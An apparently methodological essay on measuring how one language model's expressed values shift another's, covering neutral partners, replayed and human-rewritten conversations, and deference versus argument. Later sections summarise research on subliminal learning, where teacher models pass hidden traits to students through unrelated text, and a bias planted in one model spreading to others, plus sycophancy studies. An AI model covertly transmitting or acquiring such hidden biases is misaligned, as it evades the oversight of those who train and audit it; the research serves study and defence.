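The controlled effect is 0.4 against one neutral partner and 0.3 against the other. These results are consistent because the second neutral partner expressed more benevolence, and the focal model moved by about 0.22 points for each extra point of benevolence in the partner's turns, whichever pair the laboratory compares. The scores also explain the common part of 0.1. The neutral sibling scored 3.4, which is 0.45 points to the achievement side of the midpoint (3.85) between the achievement sibling and the benevolence model. At 0.22 per point, that lean accounts for the whole 0.1, so there is no need to assume that firmness had an effect.

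Real results will rarely fit a line this closely. If a neutral partner's effect falls far from the line, that partner probably differs from the others in some way besides the value, such as how well it argues. The relationship may also curve, especially near the ends of the scale. But the method doesn't require a partner that scores zero on every value.

A neutral partner may be so dull that the focal model writes less to it. Writing about a subject can shift a model's scores even without a partner, so D(neutral) may then be too small. The laboratory can set the same turn length for both partners, have each ask one question per turn, and compare how much the focal model writes in reply. It should adjust the instructions in pilot runs and then keep every conversation, as with a partner that strays from its assigned side.

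Strict matching can remove part of the influence under study. Concern for the other speaker may lead a benevolent partner to ask more questions, and the effect of those questions is influence in the broad sense. A smaller set of runs without the limits on length and questions would show how much difference the limits make.

Using several neutral partners also guards against the quirks of any one of them. *The Assistant Axis* used three different models to play the user for this reason. The laboratory might use a sibling trained on balanced answers, another trained to care about something unrelated, and an ordinary model with no value instruction. It should report the controlled effect against each. If the effect is between 0.3 and 0.5 with all of them, the choice of neutral partner matters little. If it is 0.4 with one and zero with another, the laboratory has to find out how the two partners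 differ before attributing any effect to benevolence.

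## Scripted partners and replayed conversations

A neutral sibling and the benevolence model both read and answer what the focal model writes. The 0.4-point difference between them could therefore come from the benevolence model's words or from how it responds, for instance by using something the focal model has just admitted. A scripted partner helps separate the two because its turns are fixed, so it cannot respond to the focal model.

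The laboratory can write the script in advance, choosing the position, length and tone of every turn. Or it can replay a live partner. It first runs a normal conversation between the two models and saves the benevolence model's turns. It then feeds those turns one at a time to a fresh instance of the achievement model, regardless of what that instance writes in between.

Suppose that in the original conversation the achievement model says it would move abroad for a promotion, and the benevolence model asks whom it would miss. The achievement model names its brother. The benevolence model replies, "Then ask your brother what he would choose," and the next few turns are about him. In the replay, the fresh instance also says it would move abroad for the promotion, so the question about whom it would miss still fits, but it answers that it would miss its old team. The next saved turn tells it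 to ask a brother it has never mentioned, which doesn't respond to what it just said. The focal model might ignore the remark, ask what its partner means, or invent a brother to keep the conversation going.

A written script can avoid this problem if every turn makes sense whatever came before it, but the partner may then sound like someone reading out a list.

### Subtracting a replay of the same partner

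The effect of responding live is the difference between a live partner and a replay of that partner:

effect of live response = D(live) − D(replay)

If replaying the benevolence model raises the focal model's score from 3.1 to 3.8, the effect is 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. That is not yet value-specific, because any partner that answers questions may have more influence than a recording. The laboratory also has to replay the neutral sibling. Suppose it gets these results:

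| Partner | Live | Replayed | Effect of live response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence model | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Neutral sibling | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Of the 0.4 points, 0.3 remain when neither partner can respond, and 0.1 depends on how the benevolence model responds. If scores vary equally in all four conditions, the laboratory needs twice as many conversations in each condition to estimate the 0.1 as precisely as the 0.4, because the 0.1 combines four averages instead of two.

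Incoherence can make live response look more important than it is. If the focal model stops taking a replayed partner seriously after the partner mentions a non-existent brother, D(replay) falls. The subtraction then overstates the benefit of responding well, because the result includes the drop caused by incoherence.

The comparison can also err in the other direction, by understating how much the partner's responses matter. The benevolence model wrote the saved turns in response to another instance of the same focal model, so if the fresh instance says much the same things, those turns suit it almost as well. With the temperature at zero and perfectly repeatable software, the fresh instance would write exactly the same replies. The replay would then reproduce the live conversation, and the difference would be zero however much the partner's responses had mattered. The temperature therefore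 has to be above zero. A judge should also count how many saved turns still fit what the focal model has just written, since a small difference means little if nearly all of them do.

The laboratory should replay every saved conversation equally often, so that the live and replayed conditions contain the same partner text overall. Discarding incoherent replays would break that match. The laboratory can also check the set-up by letting the partner open the conversation. Because an opening turn isn't a reply, a probe right after it should give the same average score in both conditions.

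### Mapping a response with fixed answers

Fixed text also lets an experimenter change the partner's expressed value in small steps and measure how far the focal model moves each time. In *ValueFlow*, Liu and colleagues showed a model five answers to a question such as "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?" and asked for an updated answer of up to 50 words. Other models had written the five answers without seeing anything from the focal model. Some of these models had prompts such as "You are an agent that strongly values Equality", and the researchers varied the strength of this push in eleven steps.

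They then fitted a line for each of the 56 values:

y = βx̄ + c

Here x̄ is the average value score of the five answers and y is the focal model's score, both from 0 to 10. The constant c is the predicted y when x̄ is zero. The slope β is the number of points y rises when x̄ rises by one. This is the susceptibility that ranged from 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.61 for Gemma3-27B. If the average of the five answers rises from 4 to 8, Llama's score would therefore rise by about 1.3 points and Gemma's by about 2.4.

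The slope also depends on the value. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.63 for achievement and 0.47 for benevolence. These slopes may describe movement in different directions, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that an achievement partner has more influence than a benevolence partner. Liu and colleagues pushed the focal model toward a value if its initial score on that value was below 6, and away from it otherwise. Chat models tend to score high on benevolence, so its slope probably describes how far a model follows others away from benevolence. The slope for movement toward benevolence could be larger or smaller.

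Texts with the same average value score can have different effects. In one comparison with Qwen3-8B, the five answers came from models that either shared a background, such as a country and a field of work, or had five different ones. The average value score was roughly the same, but the slopes were higher with the more varied answers. A script that makes one point in the same way twenty times may therefore have less effect than a live partner with the same benevolence score. Replaying the live partner's own turns keeps both the variety and the score.

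Liu and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone alone could move the focal model. They told the other models to have strong opinions and state them confidently, without saying which value to favour. Across ten values, the gap between the focal model's highest and lowest scores averaged 1.94 points, compared with 6.12 when the prompts pushed a value. They attribute the 4.18-point difference, 68% of the larger gap, to the value content.

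That share may be too low. The confident models still answered questions about values, so their text expressed their default values, perhaps more strongly than usual. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is also never negative, so it includes any irregular variation between the steps.

One of their smaller experiments covered three topics, including the running example of what makes a meaningful career. A first model outlined an opinion piece, a second wrote it and a third polished it. When the first model's prompt told it to value detachment from worldly concerns, the finished pieces scored 6.89 out of 7 for detachment, compared with 3.00 without that instruction. The second and third models were not given the instruction and could not talk to the first, so text can carry a value through two further models without any live exchange. But the second model was asked to write up the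 outline, which it could do without any change in its own values. To detect such a change, an experimenter would have to ask it about something else.

### A number from another participant

A script can be much shorter than a written opinion. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) uses a template containing a question (such as "Do you personally value promoting green energy?"), the model's current opinion and a summary of its peers' views. The model then answers yes or no, with the order of the two options randomised. If the summary gives only positions, the model reads no arguments that could persuade it.

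Dhayalkar used an even barer message, just a number, to measure how models revise their confidence in factual claims. Each test began with a question about how confident the model was that a claim was true. Dhayalkar supplied an answer, say 20%, as if the model had given it. The next message gave another participant's estimate as 80% and asked for an updated figure. Dhayalkar removed nearly all the random variation by averaging every possible two-digit answer, weighted by the probability the model gave it, instead of sampling one.

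The tests crossed seven starting positions with seven peer positions, from 5% to 95%, and four ways of wording the peer's message. With 45 claims, that makes 7 × 7 × 4 × 45 = 8,820 tests per model. Another 315 tests per model had no peer message, so the total over eight models is 73,080.

The realized weight expresses how far the model moved as a share of its distance from the peer:

λ = (new answer − old answer) / (peer's estimate − old answer)

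Take a model that starts at 20% and hears 80% from its peer:

| New answer | λ | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 / 60 = 0.5 | Averaging: the model moved halfway to the peer |
| 20% | 0 / 60 = 0 | Ignoring: the model did not move |
| 14% | −6 / 60 = −0.1 | Repulsion: the model moved away from the peer |

An answer of 80% would give a weight of 1, and anything higher would mean the model had moved past its peer's position. The share of updates with negative weights ranged from 4.7% for Mistral-7B to 24.2% for Gemma-2-9B, counting only tests in which the two positions were at least 30 points apart.

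Some of this apparent repulsion may be drift, and the tests without a peer, in which the model only reconsidered its estimate, help show how much. Suppose a model starts at 50% and drops to 40% when it reconsiders alone. After a peer says 80%, it answers 45%. Its realized weight is (45 − 50) / 30 = −0.17, which looks like repulsion. But the peer raised the model's answer by 5 points compared with reconsidering alone, so a weight corrected for drift would be (45 − 40) / 30 = +0.17.

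Dhayalkar did not correct the weights this way but used the no-peer tests for a related measure. With Llama-3.1-8B, 41.4% of updates landed outside the range between the model's old answer and its peer's. Only 3.7% did so in the direction opposite to the model's drift, so drift could account for most of the rest. The control may slightly overstate drift because, as Hao and colleagues found, an invitation to reconsider can itself prompt changes.

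The supplied starting positions probably cause some of the drift. If a model's own estimate is that octopuses almost certainly have three hearts, telling it to start at 5% doesn't change that estimate, and its answers may return to it as soon as they can. Llama's answers fit this explanation. They rose by an average of 19 points for true claims and fell by 9 for false ones, although the peers were as often below the starting position as above it. Qwen2.5-0.5B's answers rose by more than 20 points for both, which looks more like a tendency to agree that claims are true. Experiments on values should start from the focal model's own answers where possible, because otherwise they will measure its return to those answers from an assigned position.

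The four wordings gave the same number plainly, confidently, hesitantly, or in a longer neutral sentence, which checks whether length alone has an effect. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate populations of 10,000 models over thirty rounds. For Qwen2.5-3B, with the same starting positions and network, the final average was 30% when peers sounded certain and 61% when they said they were guessing. Small differences build up over the simulated rounds, so a single message would matter far less. Still, a written script should match the live partner's tone, or the comparison will include the effect of sounding more or less certain.

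These experiments tested models with at most 9 billion parameters on factual claims. A number also comes without reasons, so the weights are weak evidence of how the achievement model would respond to a good argument for benevolence.

### How much a replay loses

Studies of task performance provide the closest evidence on what happens when a replay replaces a live partner. Any conclusion about values drawn from them is an inference, because a model could complete a task equally well with either partner and still express different values afterwards.

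Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TurnFlow*, tested assistants on conversations in which a simulated user reveals requirements bit by bit. One user needs a children's camp that costs under 500 yuan and does not clash with Saturday swimming lessons. The assistant passes if its final answer respects everything that still applies. The researchers ran the same 200 cases in four ways:

| What the assistant received | Cases passed |
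|---|---|
| A live simulated user | 36.5% |
| User turns replayed from another run | 35.0% |
| A complete earlier conversation, with only the final answer left to write | 32.5% |
| The user's facts in fixed templates | 43.5% |

Replaying the user's turns lowered the pass rate by 1.5 points, or three cases out of 200. The templates raised it by 7 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the facts being easier to spot in the templates than in a live user's messages. A written script can therefore outperform a live partner because it is clearer, and subtracting its effect would understate the value of responding, or even make it appear negative.

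Similar averages can hide large changes in individual cases. Chen and colleagues took cases that one assistant had passed in live conversation and another had failed, and gave each assistant the user turns from the other's conversation. Assistants that had failed then passed 45.8% of the time, and those that had passed then failed 54.2% of the time. When assistants received the user turns from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of results changed. The researchers conclude that saved user turns partly reflect the model the user was originally talking to.

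The results with user turns alone are weaker evidence for this than they look. A failure rate of 54.2% is a pass rate of 45.8%, so assistants passed equally often whether their borrowed turns came from a successful conversation or a failed one. The source may still have mattered if its effect happened to cancel out the difference between assistants that had failed live and those that had passed. But perhaps any new set of user turns, including turns from a second live conversation with the same assistant, would have changed about half of the results, a possibility the experiment did not test.

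The evidence is better for whole conversations. The assistant received the user's turns and everything the other assistant had written, and wrote only the final answer. With the history of a successful conversation, assistants passed 62.5% of the cases they had previously failed. With the history of a failed one, they passed 39.6% of the cases they had previously passed. The borrowed history thus reversed the original ranking.

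This is a reason for the laboratory to replay a partner's turns only to the kind of model that originally received them. If it records the turns with an achievement model and replays them to a differently trained model, it changes how well the words fit and also removes the partner's ability to respond. It should also record two live conversations for each topic to see how much the results vary without replay.

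Chen and colleagues also show how a pre-planned partner can go wrong. They gave one simulated user a fixed plan for what to do in each turn, but let a model choose the wording. In the camp case, this user first said that one camp was the only option, then switched to another in its last turn because the plan required it. Annotators judged that only 14 of 40 such conversations tested what they were meant to test, compared with 35 of 40 with a user that adapted to the assistant. Other failures included leaving out a crucial fact and giving away the answer. A value partner with a fixed plan could likewise concede a point in one turn and argue against it in the next.

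Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, found smaller losses. They had models translate six-turn conversations between two people who do not share a language. In some conversations both sides followed a fixed transcript, while in others simulated users replied to the translations they received. Across two translating models and six language pairs, the live conversations scored significantly higher in four of the twelve comparisons, and the other eight showed no significant difference. Haznitrama and Oh conclude that replays recover most of what live conversations measure, at a fraction of the cost.

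Translation is an easy case for a replay, because a translator can usually do well from the current message alone. Letting one of the models see the earlier turns improved its scores by at most 2.4 points. Influence on values may build up over many turns, which would give an adaptive partner more chances to affect the result. The twelve comparisons also do not isolate responsiveness, since the live and fixed conversations had different content. Both models scored above 90% with the fixed transcripts, so there was little room for live conversation to improve their scores.

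A replay also changes the focal model's own replies. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2027) kept the user's messages but replaced everything the model had written before its final answer with "Acknowledged." Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose slightly, from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the effect varied widely by task. Scores rose by 0.22 on tasks that required calling software functions and fell by 0.13 on coding tasks, where the earlier replies were presumably useful drafts.

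As Li and colleagues point out, these effects do not include any change in what the user would have said next. A live user who received "Acknowledged" several times in a row would probably complain.

They also found that replays need a control. In a separate experiment, they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly. Some of those conversations would have gone better on a second attempt without any edit, so the researchers also replayed 40 of them unedited. The edited replays scored 0.085 higher on average than the unedited ones. Even at temperature zero, runs did not repeat exactly. Of 60 edits selected for their large effects, only 43 had an effect in the same direction, or none, in all three runs.

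The laboratory can use this method to find out how the benevolence model changes the focal model's score. It can take the saved live conversations, replace the achievement model's replies with "Acknowledged", and repeat the probe. If the shift falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a good part of it depended on the achievement model's own replies, such as its admission that it would miss its brother. A live partner is much better than a recording at drawing out such admissions. The laboratory should also repeat the probe on the unedited conversations, so that it does not mistake ordinary variation for an effect of removing the replies.

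## Human-written transcripts with the same content

A replay prevents the benevolence model from responding, but it keeps the model's points and its exact wording. To separate the two, the laboratory can have people make the same points in their own words and show the result to a fresh instance of the achievement model. If the human version raises the benevolence score as much as the replay does, the arguments and the position they support are enough to explain the replay's effect. If the replay raises it more, the model's wording has some effect beyond its arguments.

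No published study appears to have used a complete human-written transcript as the control for a model partner, so the evidence comes from experiments that tested parts of the method.

### Building a matched version

The laboratory starts with a saved conversation. One person lists, in order, every claim, reason, example, concession and question in the benevolence model's turns. A second person, who has not seen those turns, uses the list to write new ones of about the same length as the originals. A writer who worked from the originals would probably keep some of their phrases.

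The list has to record questions and concessions as well as claims, because people and models structure their turns differently. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people asked an assistant for help with the board game Othello, and models then simulated those people. The models named specific squares more often than the people did, and less often did only one thing in a turn.

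Suppose one of the benevolence model's turns makes four points:

| Point on the list | Benevolence model's turn | Human writer's first draft |
|---|---|---|
| Concedes that the promotion matters | I can see how much this promotion means to you. | Fair enough, you obviously want this promotion a lot. |
| Asks whether funerals are about job titles | But at the last funeral you went to, did anyone mention a job title? | Did job titles come up at the last funeral you were at, though? |
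| Claims that people remember who helped them | People remember who was there for them when things were hard. | What sticks with people is who helped them through a bad patch. |
| Asks who would lose out | If you take the post, who will you no longer be there for? | So who are you going to abandon if you go? |

Raters then score both versions for stance and for how forcefully they argue, without knowing which came from a model. For stance, they can use the six-point benevolence scale the judge used for the partners' turns. To check that the human version is complete, a rater who has seen only that version lists its points, and the laboratory compares the list with the original.

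The draft would pass on stance and completeness but probably fail on strength, because "abandon" is accusatory. The writer could change the last sentence to "So if you go, who won't be able to count on you any more?" This would also lengthen the draft from 44 words to 48, the length of the model's turn.

Changes in the strength of a statement are easy to miss. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a model paraphrase insulting sentences about dolphins, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. One paraphrase changed "competing violently" for mates to "passionately vying" for them. The model that checked fidelity accepted it, and only a second check with a stricter prompt caught the change.

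Models may also sound surer than people who make the same point. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than humans who had a financial incentive, and suggests that this may be because its wording conveyed more conviction. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference between how well models and humans persuade people. A human-written version therefore won't necessarily be less persuasive, but the laboratory has to check whether it is.

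It should also set in advance how close the ratings must be. With only a few raters, quite different versions may show no significant difference, so it is better to accept the match only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within, say, a quarter of a point of zero. Rahman and colleagues used a test of this kind to show that the three shorter forms of their values questionnaire agreed to within half a point.

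Having a model write the new version would be cheaper, but the model's own leanings could get into the text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve people's social media posts while keeping their voice and meaning. Gemma-3-12B made posts more favourable towards every topic except atheism, where it made them less favourable. Across models and topics, the direction of the edits was moderately correlated with the opinions the models gave when asked directly (r = 0.41). A model that favours universalism might therefore make the neutral sibling's arguments warmer without being asked. Human writers have leanings too, but the laboratory can divide the work among many writers.

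Once the human-written versions pass, the laboratory feeds them to the focal model the same way as the saved turns in a replay, with the same system prompt, opening message and description of the partner. A remark about a brother the focal model never mentioned, for example, will be as out of place in the human version as in the replay. Comparing the two largely cancels the effect of such mismatches, whereas comparing the human version with the live conversation would not.

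### A fixed text from an experiment with people

The laboratory can learn from the fixed summary that Rahman and colleagues gave the control group in their study of people giving advice. The researchers had the three models that the other groups talked with (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) restate the considerations in each dilemma. Another model merged the answers into a passage of about 350 words, and the researchers checked that the passage's embedding was close to those of all three sources. The control group saw the passage in the same chat window as the other groups, under the same "AI assistant" heading, but with no box for a reply.

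The control's content thus came from the same models as the conversations, and its presentation changed only where necessary. The match was still loose. Everyone with the same dilemma read the same passage, while people in the conversation groups could discuss considerations that weren't in it. The conversation groups also spent about 3.7 minutes longer on that part of the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of interacting from that of the extra time. A human-written version of each saved conversation would improve on both points because it has the same content and number of turns.

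A model wrote the passage, so this control kept a model's writing style but removed the conversation. Comparing a human transcript with a replay instead removes the model's style and keeps the conversation. The laboratory should not rely on embeddings to check that the transcript and replay have the same content, because texts that argue opposite sides of a question can have similar embeddings.

Another of Rahman and colleagues' comparisons could help check completeness. They compared each person's written advice with the messages that person had received and with messages from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the messages the person had received. The laboratory could similarly show raters a human version next to two lists of points, one from the right conversation and one from another conversation about careers. If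 raters often pick the wrong list, the human version is too vague.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) comes closest to a full parallel transcript, but in it a model wrote new versions of human lines, not the reverse. It started from a human-written role-play script of 24 exchanges. A fine-tuned Llama 3 model then wrote its own version of 23 of the scripted character's turns, and people rated the quality of both versions. The model had no list of points to cover, and the ratings didn't measure any change in a reader's values.

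### What the comparison isolates

The effect of the model's wording is the difference between the replay and its human version:

effect of wording = D(replay) − D(human version)

If the benevolence model's turns raise the focal model's score by 0.7 and the human version raises it by 0.6, the effect is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. This difference could arise even if the model's wording conveyed nothing benevolent, because models may respond more to text that a model wrote.

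*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) provides some evidence for such a taste. It reanalyses an experiment by Laurito and colleagues in which five models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one by a human and one by a model. They chose the model's description 78% of the time for products, 63% for films and 61% for research papers. Human judges liked the model-written product descriptions much less than the models did. Choosing a product is not the same as changing an expressed value, so the size of this preference is a poor guide to how much more influence the replay might have than the human version.

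The laboratory therefore needs human versions of the neutral sibling's turns as well. Suppose it gets these results:

| Partner | Replayed | Human version | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence model | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Neutral sibling | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The neutral sibling's wording adds as much as the benevolence model's, so none of the wording effect is specific to benevolence. If the laboratory had only the first row, it would have attributed the 0.1 points added by the benevolence model's wording to that model's values.

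This subtraction works only if the focal model has no preference between the two partners' writing apart from their values. Żatuchin's analysis is fairly encouraging. Models chose their own descriptions only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from chance and each text's general appeal, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Their preference seems to be mostly for model-written text in general. But some models' descriptions were more popular than others', which is another reason to build both partners from the same base model with the same training procedure.

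### How much arguments do without a partner

The human-written version can only have much effect if the arguments themselves do. In *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) asked five models 30 contested questions about history, politics and religion. Some prompts contained only the question, while others added a plain paragraph of three to seven one-sentence arguments for one side. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the study used the majority answer.

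When given the arguments, gpt-oss-120b answered yes to 18 of the 30 questions, up from 4. Llama-3.3-70B went from 3 to 13, and Mistral 7B from 0 to 3. The models saw the arguments without a conversation or a named speaker, so much of a benevolence partner's influence could plausibly come from its arguments alone. In the careers conversation, the human-written version would also keep the partner's examples, concessions and questions, which these sentences lacked.

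Cisneros-Velarde then replaced each question's arguments with arguments from another question. Llama-3.3-70B answered yes to only 2 questions, one fewer than with no arguments. Cisneros-Velarde takes this as evidence that the content of the arguments, rather than sycophancy, caused the shift. The result does show that the model wasn't just reacting to a one-sided list. But the borrowed arguments also took no position on the question being asked, so a model that copied whatever position it read would have stopped shifting its answers too.

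The effect of the arguments depended on how the question was asked. When the prompt stated the viewpoint, added "Right?" and asked for a yes or no, the arguments did not change any answer to yes in any of the five models. When the same prompt asked for "I agree" or "I disagree", all five models changed their answers to some questions. If the human-written version seems to have no effect, the laboratory should try a second form of question before concluding that arguments don't matter.

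### How exact a match can be

Two sentences with the same meaning can get different answers from a model. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four models how much they agreed with 239 policy statements on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers also reworded the statements without changing their meaning. One statement said that event organisers should be able to request a vaccination certificate. One rewording made the certificate the subject of a passive sentence, another moved it to the front ("It is the vaccination certificate that…"), and a third replaced "request" with "make a request for".

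The typical gap between the original and a rewrite follows from the variance due to wording:

typical gap = √(2 × variance due to wording)

For Gemma-3-4B and "It is…" sentences, the variance was 0.76, which gives a gap of 1.2 points. For Qwen3-14B and phrases like "make a request for", it was 0.04, a gap of 0.3 points. The other combinations were in between. Each score was the average of 30 answers, so chance accounts for little of this. A statement's topic still mattered more than its wording.

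These gaps concern the wording of the question being answered. The laboratory keeps its probe fixed and varies text that the focal model read earlier, and the wording of that text may matter less. But the laboratory is looking for an effect of 0.1 points or smaller, and no writer can match a turn closely enough to rule out a wording effect of that size.

The practical answer is to use many writers. Accidental differences between sentences should mostly cancel over twenty turns and many conversations, but a writer's habits won't. Someone who always softens the last sentence will lower the score in every transcript. If such habits make D(human version) vary between writers with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, then averaging over k writers leaves a standard error of

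0.2 / √k

That is 0.2 with one writer and 0.05 with sixteen. Showing one writer's transcript to the focal model a thousand times doesn't reduce the 0.2. Żatuchin found the same kind of limit when planning a future version of the product experiment. With five models, raising the number of trials per combination from 200 to 3,000 increased the chance of detecting a five-point preference from 66% to 85%. Eight models did as well with 200 trials per combination.

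Having each writer work on turns from both the benevolence model and the neutral sibling also helps, because the writer's habits then partly cancel in the difference between the two partners.

Text features known to be associated with persuasion deserve special attention. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of human-written replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. In each pair, only one reply had changed the poster's mind. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

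Longer replies and replies with links were more likely to persuade both humans and models. Models, but not clearly humans, also favoured bullet points and numbered lists and were less often persuaded by replies that used "we" and "our". Humans preferred replies that brought in new vocabulary, while models preferred those that stayed close to the words of the original post. These are correlations, based on judgments that a reply would change one's mind and not on measured changes in values. The laboratory can still use them to choose which features to compare between the two versions, such as how many of the focal model's own words each one uses.

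The study also shows that human raters may find two versions equally forceful when a model does not, which weakens their check on strength. The models' judgments disagreed with the posters' in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another much more than with humans, so the laboratory could ask a few other models to rate the versions as well.

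However, the laboratory shouldn't keep revising the human version until those models find it equally persuasive. If the benevolence model's wording carries something that only models respond to, those revisions would remove the effect under study. The human raters should decide whether the two versions match closely enough, and the laboratory should report the models' ratings next to the results.

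### Traits that the meaning of a text does not show

Wording might carry a value even when the arguments are the same. The best reason to take this possibility seriously is subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues described in 2025. They prompted a teacher model to love owls and had it produce sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, even though the researchers had removed any output that referred to the trait.

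Gisler and colleagues tested something closer to a content-matched transcript. Their teacher, a copy of GPT-4.1 nano prompted to love one animal, paraphrased sentences on subjects such as microscopes. The researchers used a judge model to score each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and kept only those above 0.95. They trained one student on 10,000 of these paraphrases, and another on paraphrases of the same sentences by a teacher without that prompt.

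| Teacher's favourite animal | Extra preference from paraphrases of unrelated sentences | Extra preference from paraphrases of insults about the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |

The student's preference for dolphins increased even when all its training sentences were unkind to them. The effect was only 2 to 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it was not significant for owls. The second check rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases. The researchers read the rejected paraphrases of insults and found only nine that softened or reversed the original, so obvious changes in meaning are unlikely to explain the effect.

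These experiments changed the student's weights by training it on the teacher's output, so they do not show that merely reading the benevolence model's wording would affect a focal model. At least one later paper, *Thought Virus*, tested for influence within conversation. It reports that a bias planted in one of six communicating models, using a prompt with no obvious connection to the bias, spread to the others without any training, weakening along the way.

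Research on what causes the effect suggests how to look for it in the careers conversations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the transfer depends mostly on the few places in a text where teachers with different traits would have chosen different words or parts of words. A writer working from a list of points would replace most of those choices, while someone lightly editing the model's turns might leave many in place.

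The transfer also seems to depend on a shared origin. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen and OLMo models on each other's number sequences and found no transfer of a preference for cats, dogs or tigers. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work reporting that transfer can occur between different models when the training material covers a broad range of subjects. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) replicated the basic effect, but not in every model.

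The laboratory could therefore run the comparison with two focal models, one that shares the partners' base model and one that doesn't. If the benevolence model's wording has an extra effect only on the model that shares their base, something like subliminal learning is a reasonable explanation. If the effect is the same on both, an ordinary difference in style that the raters missed is more likely.

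### When arguments are part of the value

A model trained toward benevolence talks about funerals and brothers because of that training. Choosing such arguments is a large part of expressing a value. A control with the same arguments therefore seems to remove much of the influence that the laboratory set out to measure.

For value-specific influence in the broad sense, this objection is correct, and the laboratory should not subtract the effect of the human version. It can still learn something from it. The human versions of the two partners' turns differ by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points, and they differ because the partners chose different things to argue. That 0.3 is part of the influence of the benevolence model's values. Together with the replays and live conversations, it divides the 0.4 points as follows:

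| Source of the difference between the benevolence model and its neutral sibling | Points |
|---|---|
| Arguments and stated position | 0.3 |
| Wording | 0 |
| Live response | 0.1 |
| Total | 0.4 |

The total is the influence in the broad sense. In the narrow sense, only the 0.1 left after excluding the first row counts, because the control is meant to match the arguments.

Even the 0.1 may be too high for the narrow sense. A live partner can fit its argument to what the focal model has just said, for example by asking what the brother it mentioned would want. The human-written version presents the same argument to an instance that has never mentioned a brother, so it matches the content but not the relevance. Some of the effect of live response may therefore come from more relevant arguments.

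The split between arguments and wording also depends on how detailed the list of points is. Suppose the list says only that people remember kindness more than success. The writer has to think of an example and might choose a retirement party where the original transcript used a funeral. If the funeral is the better example, the replay will have a larger effect, and the laboratory will count the difference as an effect of wording. If the list includes the funeral, the same difference counts as an effect of arguments. A list detailed enough to fix every word would reproduce the replay, and the effect of wording would always be zero.

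The right level of detail depends on the study, but the laboratory should choose it before seeing results. It could also have writers work from two lists, one with the partner's examples and one without. If the human version of the benevolence model's turns raises the score by 0.6 with the examples and 0.5 without them, the partner's choice of examples adds 0.1. The writers' own examples may reflect their values, so the laboratory should also give them the values questionnaire and include writers with a range of scores.

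## Telling deference to a speaker from the pull of an argument

In the human-written transcripts, the benevolence model's points raised the focal model's score by 0.3 more than its neutral sibling's points did. The focal model still received those transcripts as a partner's turns, so the 0.3 difference could come from the reasons in the text or from deference to a speaker who kept saying that people matter more than success.

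Social psychologists faced the same problem with people. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard complained that most researchers used "group" influence to cover many different social factors. They separated informational influence, in which people treat others' judgments as evidence about what is true, from normative influence, in which people go along with others to meet their expectations. According to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*, informational influence normally leads to private acceptance, meaning a real change of opinion. Someone who conforms to be liked may change only what they say in public. In the 1970s, Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur tested persuasive-arguments theory, which holds that people in groups shift because they come across new reasons, and that learning where others stand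 is not enough. In one experiment, people who learned that others had chosen differently changed their own choices if they then had time to think about the question. People who learned this but had to think about a different question did not change, nor did people who had time to think but did not know the others' choices. Knowing a position seemed to matter because it led people to look for the reasons behind it.

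Experimenters can separate a model's deference to a speaker from the influence of the argument in three ways. They can keep the text and change the named speaker, keep the speaker and remove either the reasons or the conclusion, or keep the text and change whether the model receives it as a challenge or as one of two options to judge.

### The same words from a different speaker

The laboratory can replay the benevolence model's saved turns and change only the line that introduces the speaker. In half of the runs, that line presents the speaker as the user whom the focal model is assisting, and in the other half as an unnamed third party. Any difference in the focal model's average shift between the two halves then comes from how the speaker was introduced.

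In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) ran this kind of test on four frontier models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. They took multiple-choice questions that the models answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of a wrong answer. The sentence attributed that answer either to the user or to a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

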